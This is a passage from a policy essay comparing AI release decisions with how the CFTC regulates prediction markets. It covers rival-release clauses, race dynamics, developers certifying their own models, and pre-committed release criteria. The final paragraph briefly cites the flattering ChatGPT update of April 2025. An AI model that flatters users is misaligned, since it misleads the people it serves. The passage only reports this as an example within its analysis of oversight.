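AI raises a worry similar to the CFTC's about foreign markets. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

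A rival's release does reduce what withholding can achieve, but an expected release is different from an actual one. Suppose five companies have each built the same dangerous model, and each thinks any given rival has a 50 percent chance of releasing it. Each then expects, with 94 percent probability, that at least one of the other four will release it. If that persuades them, all five release, although none wanted to go first. A company that waits until a rival has actually released the model avoids this mistake, and as Mythos shows, even a short delay gives defenders time.

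A law that binds all five would solve the problem more reliably than five separate promises. It would not reach companies abroad or models that people have already downloaded, which is why the CFTC counts displacement as an argument against a ban. But displacement is rarely complete, because many people who would use a product from their phone's app store won't look for an illegal version.

### Developers judge their own products

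An AI company that approves its own models for release has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from the models it approves. Exchanges have the same conflict when they certify their own contracts, since they earn fees from them. Bloomberg Law's *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that older exchanges, which compete with prediction markets, have complained that these markets use self-certification to create new contracts without the regulator's explicit approval. Even under the EU's AI Act, the developers of most high-risk systems will assess their own compliance.

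A company can decide to shelve its own product, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders can't tell from this case how often companies release similar products, because a close decision becomes public only if the company or a journalist reports it.

Requiring a regulator's approval for every product would remove the conflict but could overwhelm the regulator. At 1,600 contracts a year, 20 reviewers would have about three working days for each. It makes more sense to require outside approval only for products that fail the first step of the test, where the harm would be intolerable if monitoring failed. That would include a model that can break into hospitals, but not a calendar that might make time-zone errors.

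A developer can make its judgement about whether to release a product more credible by writing down before the tests which results would stop the release, and by letting outside testers publish what they find. Written criteria might have stopped the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, if they had given testers' unease as much weight as the good test scores.
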